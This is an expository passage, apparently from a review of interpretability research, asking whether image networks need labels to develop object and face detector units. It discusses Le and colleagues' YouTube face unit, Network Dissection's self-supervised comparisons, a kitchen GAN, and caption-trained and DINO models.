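Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer network without labels, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained it to reconstruct the images while keeping most of its pooled responses small. The network had about a billion adjustable weights and, unlike a convolutional network, learned separate filters for each position. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of the image patches they sampled.

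After training, they tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the best result. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces. They then compared the results with those of untrained units and of simple linear filters that used 100,000 training patches as templates.

| Test | Always "no" | Best unit, random weights | Best linear filter | Best unit after training |
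|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

The face unit made about half as many mistakes as always answering "no", and training accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the scores somewhat, though it does the same for the untrained network. The faces and the other images also came from different collections, so a unit could score well by responding to some other difference between them, such as how the photographers framed their subjects.

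A further control makes that explanation less likely. The researchers used a face detector to remove every training image that contained a face, then retrained the network. Accuracy on the same test fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter. The architecture and the training task hadn't changed, so the face unit depended on faces in the training images, or on something removed with them, such as people's upper bodies.

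The architecture and the method also mattered. Accuracy on faces fell to 78.5% without the layers that normalise local contrast. Two autoencoders of a more ordinary design reached only 72.3% and 70.9%, so training without labels wasn't enough by itself to produce a good face unit.

### Tasks that replace the labels

The self-supervised networks of 2017 learned from tasks that need no human labels, such as colouring a grey photograph, reassembling a scrambled image, putting video frames in order or predicting the sound of a scene. *Network Dissection* compared AlexNets trained on such tasks with AlexNets trained on labels, and the longer study covered 12 self-supervised networks. The self-supervised networks had many texture units but relatively few object units, and the network trained on Places365 had units for the largest number of different concepts.

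The task influenced which units appeared. The colouring network received images without colour and developed almost no colour units. The sound network had some units for people and cars, both of which make characteristic sounds. Colouring and tracking may require little more than textures, so those networks may lack object units because their tasks were easy rather than because they were trained without labels.

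This comparison has several weaknesses as a test of whether labels are necessary. Nearly all the networks used AlexNet or something close to it, but their training images differed because tasks such as tracking and ordering frames need video. The self-supervised networks' features also gave lower accuracy on several image classification datasets, and across all the networks tested, higher accuracy tended to go with more object units. Better self-supervised methods might therefore narrow the gap. However, part of the link between accuracy and object units comes from architecture, because the label-trained group included much deeper networks, while all but one of the self-supervised networks were based on AlexNet.

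In 2020, Bau and colleagues asked whether units for things such as trees and airplanes depend on training with labels for hundreds of kinds of scene. They examined a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The generator had learned from kitchen photographs without labels. Of its 15 convolutional layers, one in the middle matched the most concepts, with 19 units specific to objects, 41 to parts of objects, 6 to colours and 1 to a material.

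One of these units was active mainly when the generator drew a window. A threshold on its activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture contained a large window, though the generator also drew some windows while the unit was inactive. Object-related units can therefore form without labels, but these units help to draw objects rather than recognise them. The scene classifier, whose last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts, also differs from the generator in its architecture and training photographs. A kitchen contains fewer kinds of object than 365 kinds of scene do. People had also done some sorting of the training data by selecting the kitchen photographs.

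### Captions and newer self-supervised methods

A network trained without class labels can still learn from human descriptions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch as part of a captioning system, on photographs that each had five human-written captions. Many object units appeared in its last convolutional layer. The captions often named the objects in the photograph, so they gave the network more information about the photograph's contents than a single scene label would have.

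The same applies to CLIP, which also learns from captions. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, people predicted the responses of CLIP's units about as well as those of units in label-trained networks. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks trained on images and text came closest to people. These results suggest that a network can develop units people can understand without a fixed list of classes, but they don't separate the effect of captions from that of the much larger set of images.

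Methods in the DINO family train a network, without classes or captions, to give similar outputs for different crops and altered versions of the same photograph. This resembles training on random labels with augmentation, especially if each photograph has its own label. Maennel and colleagues similarly describe an older method, Exemplar-CNN, as random labelling with one class per image and extensive augmentation.

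The success of augmentation with random labels is some reason to expect DINO to learn more object-related structure than networks trained to colour or reassemble images. DINO trains a network to match crops of the same photograph, which often show different parts of one object, so the network has to find what they share. But the crops often share a background too, so the network could match them by the grass instead of the dog. The 2017 comparison covers only older tasks, so it is not evidence that self-supervision in general produces few object units.

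### Sufficient or necessary?

There is good evidence that labels are enough to produce detectors in the weaker sense, provided that the photographs are natural and the architecture is suitable. In *Network Dissection*, scene networks trained from different random starts had detectors for similar numbers of nameable concepts. A detector for an object can also form without a label for that object, as the airplane unit shows.

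Units can become meaningful without labels of any kind. The clearest example is the face unit in Le and colleagues' network. The network's training task included no human description of the images, yet the unit detected faces with accuracy well above that of an untrained unit. For that unit, photographs of faces mattered more than a label for faces.

It is less clear whether labels are needed for a large and varied set of object units. Le and colleagues tested only three categories, and the kitchen generator had units for a limited range of objects. The self-supervised networks of 2017 had fewer object units than the label-trained ones, but they were also trained on different tasks and often on different images. Labels may increase the number of object units and influence which objects get one, though some units can form without them.
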